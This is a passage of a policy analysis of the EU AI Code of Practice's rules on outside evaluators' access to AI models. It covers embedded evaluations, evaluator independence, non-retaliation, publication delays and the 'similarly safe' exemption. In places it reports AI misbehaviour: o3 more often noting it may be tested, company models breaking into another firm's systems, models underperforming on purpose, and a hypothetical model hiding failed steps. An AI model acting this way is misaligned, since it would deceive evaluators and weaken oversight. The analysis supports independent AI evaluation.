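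Companies have mostly given the deepest access to government institutes and a few specialist organisations, by private agreement. When outsiders apply under Measure 3.5, a company may therefore already have the right version of the model and a secure way to provide it, but never have offered either through an open application process.

### What changes when evaluators work inside the company

Even full access to a finished model leaves some questions about its training unanswered. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator with only the final version could measure the final rate but not the increase, and would have trouble finding out which part of training caused it.

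In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators have access similar to an employee's. They can test checkpoints, inspect training environments and logs, and interview the people who built the safeguards. If the company claims in writing that staff review every alarm from a monitoring system, evaluators can check the records and ask the reviewers what happens on a busy day.

Other industries have had inspectors on site for decades. Each American nuclear power plant has at least two resident inspectors, and the country's largest banks have permanent on-site examiners. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation of AI models "preferred but currently unfeasible". A year later, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment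 of a frontier developer's internal systems.

During the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week test of its internal monitoring, as Soni and Mehraj reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two organisations also spent six days there investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. They had planned to stay for two days but returned twice with further questions. Even on site, they couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly.

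Letting evaluators work inside a company has its own risks. They may overhear plans unrelated to their work, and some may later join a competitor. Employees may also be less open around them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest separate workspaces, company laptops and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a competitor. They point out that with strict enough rules, evaluators could pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to join a competitor without a waiting period.

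### What the 2026 proposals ask for

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House document containing a weaker commitment. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A short review by one outside firm might satisfy that wording.

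Three proposals that month tried to make the idea more precise. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, most of which concern independence, openness and protection from retaliation. Under the condition on access, evaluators would have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior staff have for comparable risk assessments. They would also be able to speak to staff one to one. Companies could withhold sensitive data about their customers and other third parties.

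The GovAI paper, published three days later, describes the evaluators' work in more detail. It recommends that they examine at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the company's models. The company should give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. The assessment should be continuous, because companies keep changing their models and their agents' permissions, and evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months. If there are too few evaluators for this, Charnock, Williams and colleagues would temporarily accept periodic reviews with no fixed end date.

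Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is narrower, covering the risk that models secretly work against their developers. It proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. With a claim such as "no model has tried to subvert our controls during internal use", evaluators know which records they need, and readers can see whether the claim held up. However, a developer could leave its weakest area out of the claims. GovAI's continuous assessment makes surprises easier to find, but it takes more staff and is harder to finish. A sensible arrangement would combine a fixed list of claims with some time for evaluators to follow up whatever else they find.

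### The first agreements and the AI Office's call

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims, using unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027.

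This is much deeper access than Measure 3.5 requires, but Mowshowitz argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The projects are short, evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The criticism seems fair given Altman's promise, though the terms are reasonable for a first trial.

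Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture's staff should be able to observe training and speak to employees. The firm is also a business partner of Anthropic, which raises a question about Accenture's independence.

On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to submit proposals for a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines the term as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a provider's models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. The AI Office asks what access would suit different assessments, and mentions training data, incident records and models used only inside the company. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, who should judge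 their qualifications, and when a company should be able to redact a report or delay its publication.

The workshop could influence how the AI Office interprets the Code, though it won't change the Code itself. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art model evaluations in the full risk assessment, and the AI Office wants the workshop to discuss the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If its participants concluded that some risks can't be assessed properly from outside, a company that kept evaluators out might find it harder to defend its assessment of those risks. Loss of control is the most likely candidate, because much of the evidence is in training records and internal use.

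Measure 3.5 would be a weak basis for demanding embedded evaluation. It gives evaluators access to versions of a model, and its mention of on-premise access doesn't extend to staff, training data or internal documents. A company also can't replace the access duty with a few embedded evaluators, because they, like ENISA, could only count towards the adequate number of evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise wants embedded evaluation to supplement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers.

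## Who may evaluate, and what protects them

Under Measure 3.5, the company decides which evaluators get access, but it must publish its selection criteria and choose evaluators who are independent of it. It also promises not to retaliate against them for testing the model and publishing what they find, provided they meet five conditions. An evaluator can satisfy the Code's definition of independence and still have reason to please the company. The company may also be able to use one of the five conditions to delay an unwelcome report.

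### How companies select evaluators

A company may set different criteria for each kind of access, and it makes sense for the strictest to apply to a helpful-only version. A university group that studies manipulation might get access to the version on the market after submitting a research plan and proof of identity. A team that wants the helpful-only version might also have to show that its computers are secure.

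The criteria must be "suitable", which the Code doesn't define. The nearest guide is Appendix 3.5, on evaluation before release. In Zacherl's copy of the Code, it requires significant expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models and proper information security. Evaluators who need confidential commercial information must also agree to protect it. Appendix 3.4 lists some indicative qualifications for evaluation teams:

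- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

These are alternatives, so a security researcher without a degree could qualify through work experience. A company that required evaluators to have a PhD after release would be stricter than the Code is before release, and would have difficulty justifying that criterion as suitable. A criterion unrelated to the risk, such as a record of favourable reports, would be even harder to justify.

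The Code doesn't create a register of these criteria or tell companies where to publish them, so applicants have to check each company's website. News coverage deals mostly with evaluators whom companies chose in private talks, so it doesn't show which signatories have published criteria or opened an application route. A company it doesn't mention may still have done either. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* mentions experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Published criteria would partly address that concern, because rejected applicants could check the decision against them.

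### What counts as independent

The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". Under the glossary, "including" introduces a term's minimum requirements, so an evaluator with no conflict-of-interest policy doesn't qualify, even if it has never taken money from the company.

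Payment is the most obvious difficulty. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's warning that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. But the Code prohibits financial dependence, which a fee doesn't always create. A testing firm with an annual income of €2 million could afford to lose €100,000 from the company. If the company pays €1.2 million, losing the contract would probably mean dismissing staff, so the firm is financially dependent. The Code sets no threshold between these two cases. A fee of any size that depends on the result should disqualify the evaluator, because it gives the company influence over the conclusion.

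Measure 3.5 requires the company to provide free access but does not require it to pay anyone, so this problem arises mainly when the evaluator also does other work for the company. For example, Anthropic chose Accenture, a business partner, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture is so large that it could probably do without Anthropic's business and might pass a test of financial dependence, but it would still have a reason to protect the partnership. The AI Evaluator Forum wants a stricter rule under which embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

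Pooling the money for evaluations would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator for its results by withholding the next payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start. However, companies that ran the fund together could still favour lenient evaluators, so somebody else should award the grants.

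It is harder to judge whether free credits compromise an evaluator's independence. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, but AI companies have given it access and tokens. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Free access for testing can't count as dependence under the Code, because Measure 3.5 requires it and every evaluator would otherwise lose its independence once accepted.

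Credits for an evaluator's other work are different, because the company doesn't owe them and can withdraw them. An evaluator that relied on donated credits to write most of its software would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. It could reduce the problem by paying for that use itself, or by using several companies' models so that it could do without any one of them.

The Code's definition doesn't mention former employees. An organisation founded by a company's former employees can be independent of that company, and its founders may know better than anyone where to look for problems. But they may also hold shares in the company, have friends there or hope to return. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes someone who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI. Another evaluator was discussing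 a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company.

Neither case proves that anyone softened a finding. The Code's test is whether the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy is "suitable", and a policy that ignored recent jobs and pending offers would not be. Other fields have workable rules that evaluators could copy. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper as relevant. An evaluator could apply a similar period to former employment, require staff to sell their shares in the company, and take anyone negotiating a job there off the project.

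### The AI Office's scoring system

The AI Office wants to make these judgements more consistent by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In June 2026, it invited experts to apply for a workshop on the subject. It selected 20 organisations for their experience in evaluating models and their work on AI governance. Nineteen attended the online workshop on 15 July, where the Office presented its proposal, according to the European Commission's 21 October summary, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

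Under the proposal, evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skills to test for it, and the company should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. Participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns, asking for clarification of the scoring system and suggesting changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a separate written report, which it may revise as the field develops. The summary gives only the general subjects of the objections, and the individual replies are in that report.

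Financial and management independence understandably needed more work, because experience comes in degrees and is easy to score, whereas the Code requires evaluators to have "no" dependence. Scores could help the Office distinguish between a firm that gets 5% of its income from a company and one that gets 60%. But expertise should not make up for a lack of independence. If the Office averaged two marks out of ten, an evaluator with nine for expertise and three for independence would score six, the same as one with six for each. The Office could prevent this by setting a minimum mark for independence.

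The scores would also matter more before release than after. The European Commission's call for participants concerned organisations that evaluate models under the Code, particularly when companies engage them, and excluded experts whom the Commission appoints. The same definition of independence applies before and after release, so the Office could use its independence criteria for both, but the Code's minimum qualifications apply only before release. Under Measure 3.5, a company could base its own qualification criteria on the Office's, but it would still have to show that they suited the kind of access on offer.

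Scoring falls short of the accreditation scheme that the think tank Interface had asked for. The Office presents scoring as part of its compliance checks on companies, and companies will still pick their own evaluators. California has gone further in one respect. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in September 2026 its governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators.

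### How the AEF-1 standard compares

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote a standard called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Its checklist, which evaluators complete for a particular evaluation, lets readers see the evaluator's declared conflicts. The Code's definition has no such disclosure rule and is mainly used to decide who qualifies.

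Under AEF-1, the company must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on the checklist is whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that the word "simultaneously" leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. METR's assessment of Anthropic could therefore record "No" for this item, although one evaluator was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this case, which suggests that METR revealed the talks anyway.

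The criticism of the checklist is sound, but the standard is stricter than the checklist. A job offer from the company is clearly a potential conflict of interest, so the general duty to disclose should cover it. But evaluators in a hurry tend to answer only the specific items. Adding an item on the last four years and another on job negotiations would fix most of this problem.

Bak-Coleman's other objection, that AEF-1 bars control by the company under assessment but not by its rivals, also applies to the Code, which prohibits only dependence on the signatory and its associates. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, neither text would disqualify Goodfire from assessing OpenAI for that reason, though AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a rival's stake. A small investment doesn't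 show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But a rival that did control an evaluator could profit from a harsh report or learn secrets from the work. American heart associations that write medical guidelines let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not the vote.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and former staff. That is a reason for the AI Office to write its own criteria, even if it borrows AEF-1's disclosures.

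### What companies may do with the results

The rule that a company may use evaluators' results only for safety purposes allows it to repair a filter that a report shows to be faulty, but not to use the results to design a better sales pitch.

The ban on training models on test inputs or outputs without permission keeps the tests useful. Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions about computer attacks, and the model answers 60 correctly. If the company trained the next version on the correct answers, it might get 150 right without becoming much better at attacks in general. Training the model to refuse those questions might make it look safe in the test even though it would still answer slightly different ones. In both cases the evaluator would need to write a new test.

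The ban probably doesn't cover every safeguard. In the Code, "model" on its own means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a small classifier that screens requests isn't one. A company could therefore argue that it may train the classifier on an evaluator's successful attacks, since this mitigates the risk. This reading seems fair, and it lets a company close a dangerous gap quickly. But those attacks would then no longer be a fair test of the classifier, so evaluators should withhold some.

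### Why researchers asked for a safe harbour

Work that exposes a model's weaknesses can look just like an attack. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on an October 2024 workshop on outside evaluation, held by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. There, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described getting models to reveal personal information from their training data and stealing parts of a commercial model. A company that saw such activity in its logs might suspend the researcher's account or sue before learning what the work was for.

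Software security already had reporting systems, legal protections and bug bounties for outsiders who look for flaws, but general-purpose AI did not yet have equivalents. Many speakers at the workshop supported an earlier call by scholars for "safe harbors", or legal and technical protections for outside evaluators. The Code covers both kinds of protection by barring signatories from "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Suing an evaluator would be legal retaliation, and blocking or deliberately slowing their account would be technical retaliation.

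This protection probably covers only evaluators the company has given access to under Measure 3.5. A researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary paid account without applying for access has a weak claim to protection, as does one whose application the company rejected. Software companies that invite anyone to report flaws in good faith offer wider protection, and signatories could do the same.

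The promise also doesn't cover commercial pressure. A company could respond to a critical report by cancelling a separate consulting contract or no longer inviting the evaluator to test models before release. NPR found that companies hold more power than the evaluators who assess them, and that no uniform rules correct the imbalance. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, as well as protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Published selection criteria give some protection against losing future access under Measure 3.5, because past criticism of the company would hardly be a suitable criterion.

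Employees who talk to evaluators have even less protection. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Measure 3.5 protects evaluators but not the employees they talk to. Measure 8.3 lists non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but only for staff who inform the authorities. If employees become afraid to answer questions, evaluators will learn less, even if nobody has retaliated against the evaluators themselves.

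### The five conditions for protection

The company must keep its promise not to retaliate as long as the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability through testing, unless the company has expressly permitted it;
- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of Union law, and if they do access such data, collect only what is necessary, don't pass it on and delete it as soon as the law allows;
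- do not intentionally create a serious danger to the public with the access they have received;
- make no threats based on their findings against the company, users or others in the supply chain;
- follow the company's published procedure for responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities.

The word "intentionally" in the first three conditions protects evaluators who make honest mistakes. If an automated test accidentally overloads a server, the evaluator keeps its protection. The same should be true if a model under test breaks into an outside company's website without the evaluator intending it. But the Code binds only signatories, so the website's owner could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges.

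The condition on threats could cause trouble if companies read it broadly. An evaluator who demands money to keep quiet clearly breaks it. But the Code exempts disclosure under policies and timelines that the two sides agreed beforehand, so an evaluator can tell the company that it will publish in six weeks if they had agreed to that schedule. Evaluators should therefore get the timetable in writing before they start.

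### Who controls publication

The disclosure procedure must specify that the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, which is six weeks, or slightly longer with public holidays. Because the period starts when the company learns of the findings, evaluators can report a flaw at once and write the full paper while they wait.

Companies have wanted more control than this in their private agreements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Yet Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors.

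Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

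These talks concerned embedded evaluation, for which the Code has no special rules. A company's right to approve reports would be hard to defend under Measure 3.5, because a company that can reject a conclusion controls it, and the evaluator would no longer meet the definition of independence. A power to withhold consent indefinitely would also defeat the 30-day limit. Redacting a trade secret is easier to justify if the finding remains intact. For example, a report could omit how a classifier works but still state that it missed 40% of dangerous requests.

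### When publication could increase the risk

The company can delay publication beyond 30 business days if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Measure 3.5 doesn't specify who decides whether a delay meets that standard. In practice, the company will decide first, because it runs the procedure and knows how long a repair would take. The AI Office could later conclude that the company had broken its promise. An evaluator that publishes on the 31st business day, before the AI Office decides, loses its protection if the delay turns out to have been justified. Many evaluators would therefore wait even if the company had a weak case.

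The exception is reasonable for some findings. Suppose an evaluator discovers a short prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a dangerous virus, and the company needs ten weeks to repair the safeguard. Publishing the prompt after six weeks would help attackers. But the evaluator could still report that such a prompt exists and how often it works, since neither fact would let a reader reconstruct the prompt. The company should have to show why publishing even those facts would be dangerous.

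A company has a much weaker case for delay if the finding is that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. This may embarrass the company, but it is of little use to an attacker. Delay also makes less sense when nothing can reduce the danger in the meantime. If a company has already published a model's parameters, it can't repair the copies that people have downloaded, so a delay "until the flaw is fixed" might never end.

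METR's 2026 review of internal data at Anthropic is a useful parallel, though it was voluntary and did not fall under Measure 3.5. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

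Both reasons may well be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered without seeing the redacted text. The same difficulty would arise under Measure 3.5, where commercial sensitivity alone should not justify a longer delay. A company could present a trade secret as a danger to the public, and the evaluator would have trouble proving otherwise without publishing the secret.

So a company can abuse the exception, but if it argues that a flaw is too dangerous to publish, it will struggle to convince the AI Office that the same flaw doesn't affect its case for accepting the model's risks. It may then have to update its Model Report and repeat the full risk assessment. The AI Office could make use of this by asking companies to notify it whenever they invoke the exception.

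Companies could also write their disclosure procedures to leave less room for abuse. A good procedure would require written reasons for any extension, set a new date each time and let the evaluator publish a summary in the meantime. It would also let the evaluator send the full findings to the AI Office in confidence. The 30-day rule covers only publication, so it gives the company no ground to delay a confidential report.

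## How to read the exception for similarly safe or safer models

A signatory doesn't have to select or protect any evaluators for a systemic risk if its model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk. Appendix 2 of the Code sets out the conditions. They suit a company that releases several models of different sizes, but their wording leaves open to dispute which models the company may use for comparison and how far it may rely on its own judgement.

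### What makes a model a safe reference model

The company needs a safe reference model to compare its new model with. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a model qualifies if:

- it came onto the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report;
- the company has "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards;
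- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model's status as a safe reference is specific to each risk. If criminals used a model to attack a power grid, that model could hardly remain a safe reference for cyber offence, though it might still be one for harmful manipulation. For a recent model, "safe" means only that the developer judged the risk acceptable and submitted its report, whether or not the AI Office agreed.

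### What the new model has to match

The new model has to pass a comparison on three points:

- **Scenarios:** after identifying the model's risks, the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- **Scores:** on light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, the new model's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
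- **Known differences:** the company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

Including general capabilities makes the comparison stricter. Suppose a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data of a new model that reasons much better than the reference model. The new model could score lower on biology and still fail the comparison because of its higher general scores. This strictness makes sense because a model that reasons better may learn the missing biology from documents that an attacker gives it.

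The Code doesn't specify whether testers must overcome a model's refusals when they run these benchmarks. The benchmarks must be at least state-of-the-art, and companies must run them under Measure 3.2, which refers to the standards in Appendix 3, including those on elicitation. A company could argue that Appendix 3 governs the full risk assessment and that "light-weight" implies less work. However, Measure 1.2 expressly exempts quick tests from Appendix 3, and Appendix 2 contains no such exemption. If testers didn't have to overcome refusals, a model could also pass by refusing more questions than the reference model, which would defeat the purpose of the comparison.

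The company must also allow for uncertainty in the scores, the known differences and its knowledge of the reference model by "incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin". This requirement is compatible with the tolerance for a negligible margin of error, because the safety margin should grow as the measurements become less precise. If the reference model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the new model solves 58, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points. The new model could easily be better at hacking, so the company should run more tasks before it claims the exception.

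### When a reference loses its status

Suppose an evaluator shows that a reference model can break into hospital networks without help, and its developer can no longer call that risk acceptable. Any model compared with it to qualify for the exception loses that basis. The company then has six months to find another reference model or treat the dependent model as subject to the whole Code, which includes completing any parts of the full risk assessment it had skipped.

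The exception seems to still apply during those six months, so evaluators could be denied access to the dependent model when there is new reason to test it. But the grace period covers only the loss of the reference. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on the dependent model but not on the reference, the dependent model itself no longer meets the conditions, and the company should open access immediately.

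Other duties may also require the company to reassess the dependent model's risks well before the six months are over. One of the Code's examples of grounds for updating a Model Report is a serious incident involving a "similar model", and the glossary's definition of that term includes safe reference models.

Appendix 2 doesn't require a reference model to remain on the market, but post-market monitoring ends when a company withdraws a model. A withdrawn model could therefore keep its status as a reference largely because nobody is still looking for evidence against it. The company should at least keep a working copy, since it will need to run current benchmarks on both the reference model and the model compared with it.

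### Three models released together

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explained the exception using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which are its large, medium and small models. If a company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of its effort will go into Opus. Campos founded SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risks.

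The condition about similar safeguards matters a great deal in this example. A hypothetical company releases three models, Large, Medium and Small, on the same day and has no earlier model comparable to Large. The three models score 82%, 74% and 58% on general benchmarks. The table gives invented scores for dangerous capabilities and lists the models that evaluators of each risk should receive.

| Risk | Large | Medium | Small | Known differences from Large | Access owed for |
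|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 64% | 60% | 41% | Small has no biology classifier | Large and Small |
| Cyber offence | 70% | 55% | 30% | None | Large |
| Harmful manipulation | 50% | 57% | 35% | None apart from the scores | Large and Medium |
| Loss of control | 45% | 40% | 25% | Medium more often conceals failed steps | Large and Medium |

Medium fails the comparison on manipulation because the company tuned it for long personal conversations, which made it more persuasive than Large. On loss of control, Medium's scores are low enough, but it is more inclined than Large to act in ways that could lead to loss of control.

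Small is the weakest model on every benchmark, but it doesn't qualify for the exception on biology because the company left out the classifier that screens biology questions, which would have slowed the model down. Suppose the safeguards on Large let 2% of dangerous requests through, while those on Small let 20% through. If the safeguards miss easy and hard requests equally often, an attacker gets a useful answer from Large in 0.64 × 0.02 = 1.3% of attempts and from Small in 0.41 × 0.20 = 8.2%. Small is more than six times as likely to give the attacker a useful answer, and it is probably cheaper to run. If the company added the classifier and Small's rate of useful answers fell to 0.8%, it could reasonably claim the exception. The exception therefore gives companies a useful incentive to protect their cheap models properly.

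Publishing Small's parameters would also weaken its case for the exception, because the Code lists withholding them as a safeguard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer, adds architecture and deployment to the differences that a company should check.

Large also can't be a reference until the AI Office has received its Model Report. The Code lets a company acting in good faith send the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay. On a strict reading, the company would have to give external evaluators access to Medium and Small for all four risks until the full report arrived.

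A reference can be newer than the model that relies on it. If the company released a stronger Large 2 a year later and accepted its risks, it could argue that the original Large was now similarly safe or safer, and end evaluators' access to it. That fits the aim of concentrating on the most advanced models, but it could interrupt a study. A company should let evaluators finish the tests they have started.

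### Why the exception exists and why it causes concern

Outside testing takes time that both companies and evaluators are short of. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may lack staff with experience in setting up secure access, or may need them for other work. If a biosecurity laboratory can examine only one model in depth each quarter, it will usually learn more from the company's most capable model than from a weaker one with the same safeguards. A recital of the Code similarly calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and adds that companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

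Medium also adds little risk if an attacker can already use Large and both models have equally good safeguards. This does not hold if the company sells Large only to vetted customers and Medium to everybody, because the attacker can then get only Medium. Vetting customers is itself a safeguard under the Code, so Medium is then less well protected than Large, and the exception may not apply.

The main worry is that a company decides whether outsiders need to check its work. It relies on its own tests to keep external evaluators out, but those evaluators are useful partly because a company's tests can miss a dangerous ability. Because the exception refers to "no known differences", a company could even benefit from not looking very hard, although the required benchmarks and the reasonable foreseeability standard limit this. Interface's proposal to exempt only companies that could not find a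 qualified assessor would have avoided the problem.

A less drastic alternative would be to require a clear gap in capability. In another template, for developers behind the frontier, METR reserves light measures for models that score "substantially lower" than frontier models on cheap benchmarks. A gap leaves room for error in the comparison, whereas the Code can exempt a model that is just as capable as the reference model. Another option would be to give evaluators the lightest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels instead of no access. Even a week with the helpful-only version could reveal a serious mistake in the company's comparison. The Code doesn't require companies to offer this access, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

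### What falls away and what stays

The exception affects more than the access duty, and some duties lapse only if the model is similarly safe with regard to every risk.

| Duty | Effect of the exception |
|---|---|
| Access for evaluators after release | Lapses for each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
| Pre-market external evaluation | Lapses for each such risk |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Lapses if the model is similarly safe on every risk identified |
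| Public summary of the Model Report | Lapses, probably on the same condition |
| Public summary of the company's overall safety framework | Lapses if all its models are similarly safe |
| The company's own monitoring after release | Stays |
| Model Report to the AI Office | Stays, and must justify the claim |
| Reports of serious incidents, and updates when the case for accepting the risks is undermined | Stay |

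The condition for the public summary is only a probable reading, because Measure 10.2 refers to "a similarly safe or safer model" without mentioning risks. Appendix 2 grants that status for one risk at a time, so a company whose model has it only for manipulation should still have to publish what it found about cyber offence.

Researchers can still test an exempted model as ordinary customers, but they face its safeguards and the normal usage limits, and they probably have no protection against retaliation.

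METR's example framework lists lighter evaluations and reduced post-market monitoring among the benefits of the exception. Including reduced monitoring is too generous if it covers companies' own monitoring, because the exception in Measure 3.5 lifts only the duty to give evaluators access. The basis for lighter internal testing is also weak. Appendix 2 mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full risk assessment, but the only part that the Code expressly lifts is external evaluation. A company that wants to reduce its own tests has to rely on the general principle of proportionality. METR warns that its example may not fully adhere to the Code.

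### Whether "unless" covers all three kinds of access

Measure 3.5 lists the version on the market, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards, and then adds "unless the model is considered a similarly safe or safer model". This exception probably covers the whole list, since the clause starts on a new line after it. The November 2025 update of METR's example framework also applies the exception to all three items. An evaluator might argue that it covers only the last item, so that the other two always remain available.

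The harder question is which version must pass the comparison, since the Code compares single versions. Suppose a company's new model is slightly better at hacking than the reference model, but improved filters keep the risk of the version on sale about the same as the reference's. The company could plausibly claim the exception for that version, but the helpful-only version has no filters, so it would be more dangerous than the reference's helpful-only version.

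Unless the AI Office issues guidance to the contrary, the Code's rule of purposive interpretation should determine the answer in this case. To serve the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, the company should compare its version on sale with the reference model's version on sale, and its helpful-only version with the reference model's helpful-only version. In this example, it would then have to give access to the helpful-only version. Comparing a helpful-only version with a fully protected reference model would make the exception useless, because almost no model could qualify.

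### Who does the considering

Measure 3.5 doesn't specify who must consider the model similarly safe. Appendix 2 implies that it is the signatory, because it refers to signatories "making their assessment" and treats a reference's status as the signatory's decision. The signatory therefore decides first and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before withholding access.

A company can't qualify for the exception just by believing that its model is similarly safe. Under Appendix 3.5, a company can skip pre-market external evaluation if the model "is" similarly safe. Measure 3.5 uses the phrase "is considered", which a company might argue requires only an honest belief. But the phrase is followed by a reference to Appendix 2.2, whose conditions depend on scores, foreseeable effects and reasonable grounds. A company that has never run the benchmarks doesn't qualify, even if it sincerely believes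 its model is safe.

Measure 7.3 also requires the company to justify in its Model Report how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions. The Code doesn't expressly make this justification a precondition for the exception, but a company that left it out would breach Measure 7.3 and would struggle to show that it had made the assessment. The AI Office can contest a justification that it finds unconvincing. Evaluators may never see the justification, because the exception can also remove the duty to publish a summary of the report. A company that relies on the exception to reject an application should at least tell the applicant which reference model it used and for which risk.

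### Whether an old model can be a reference without a full assessment

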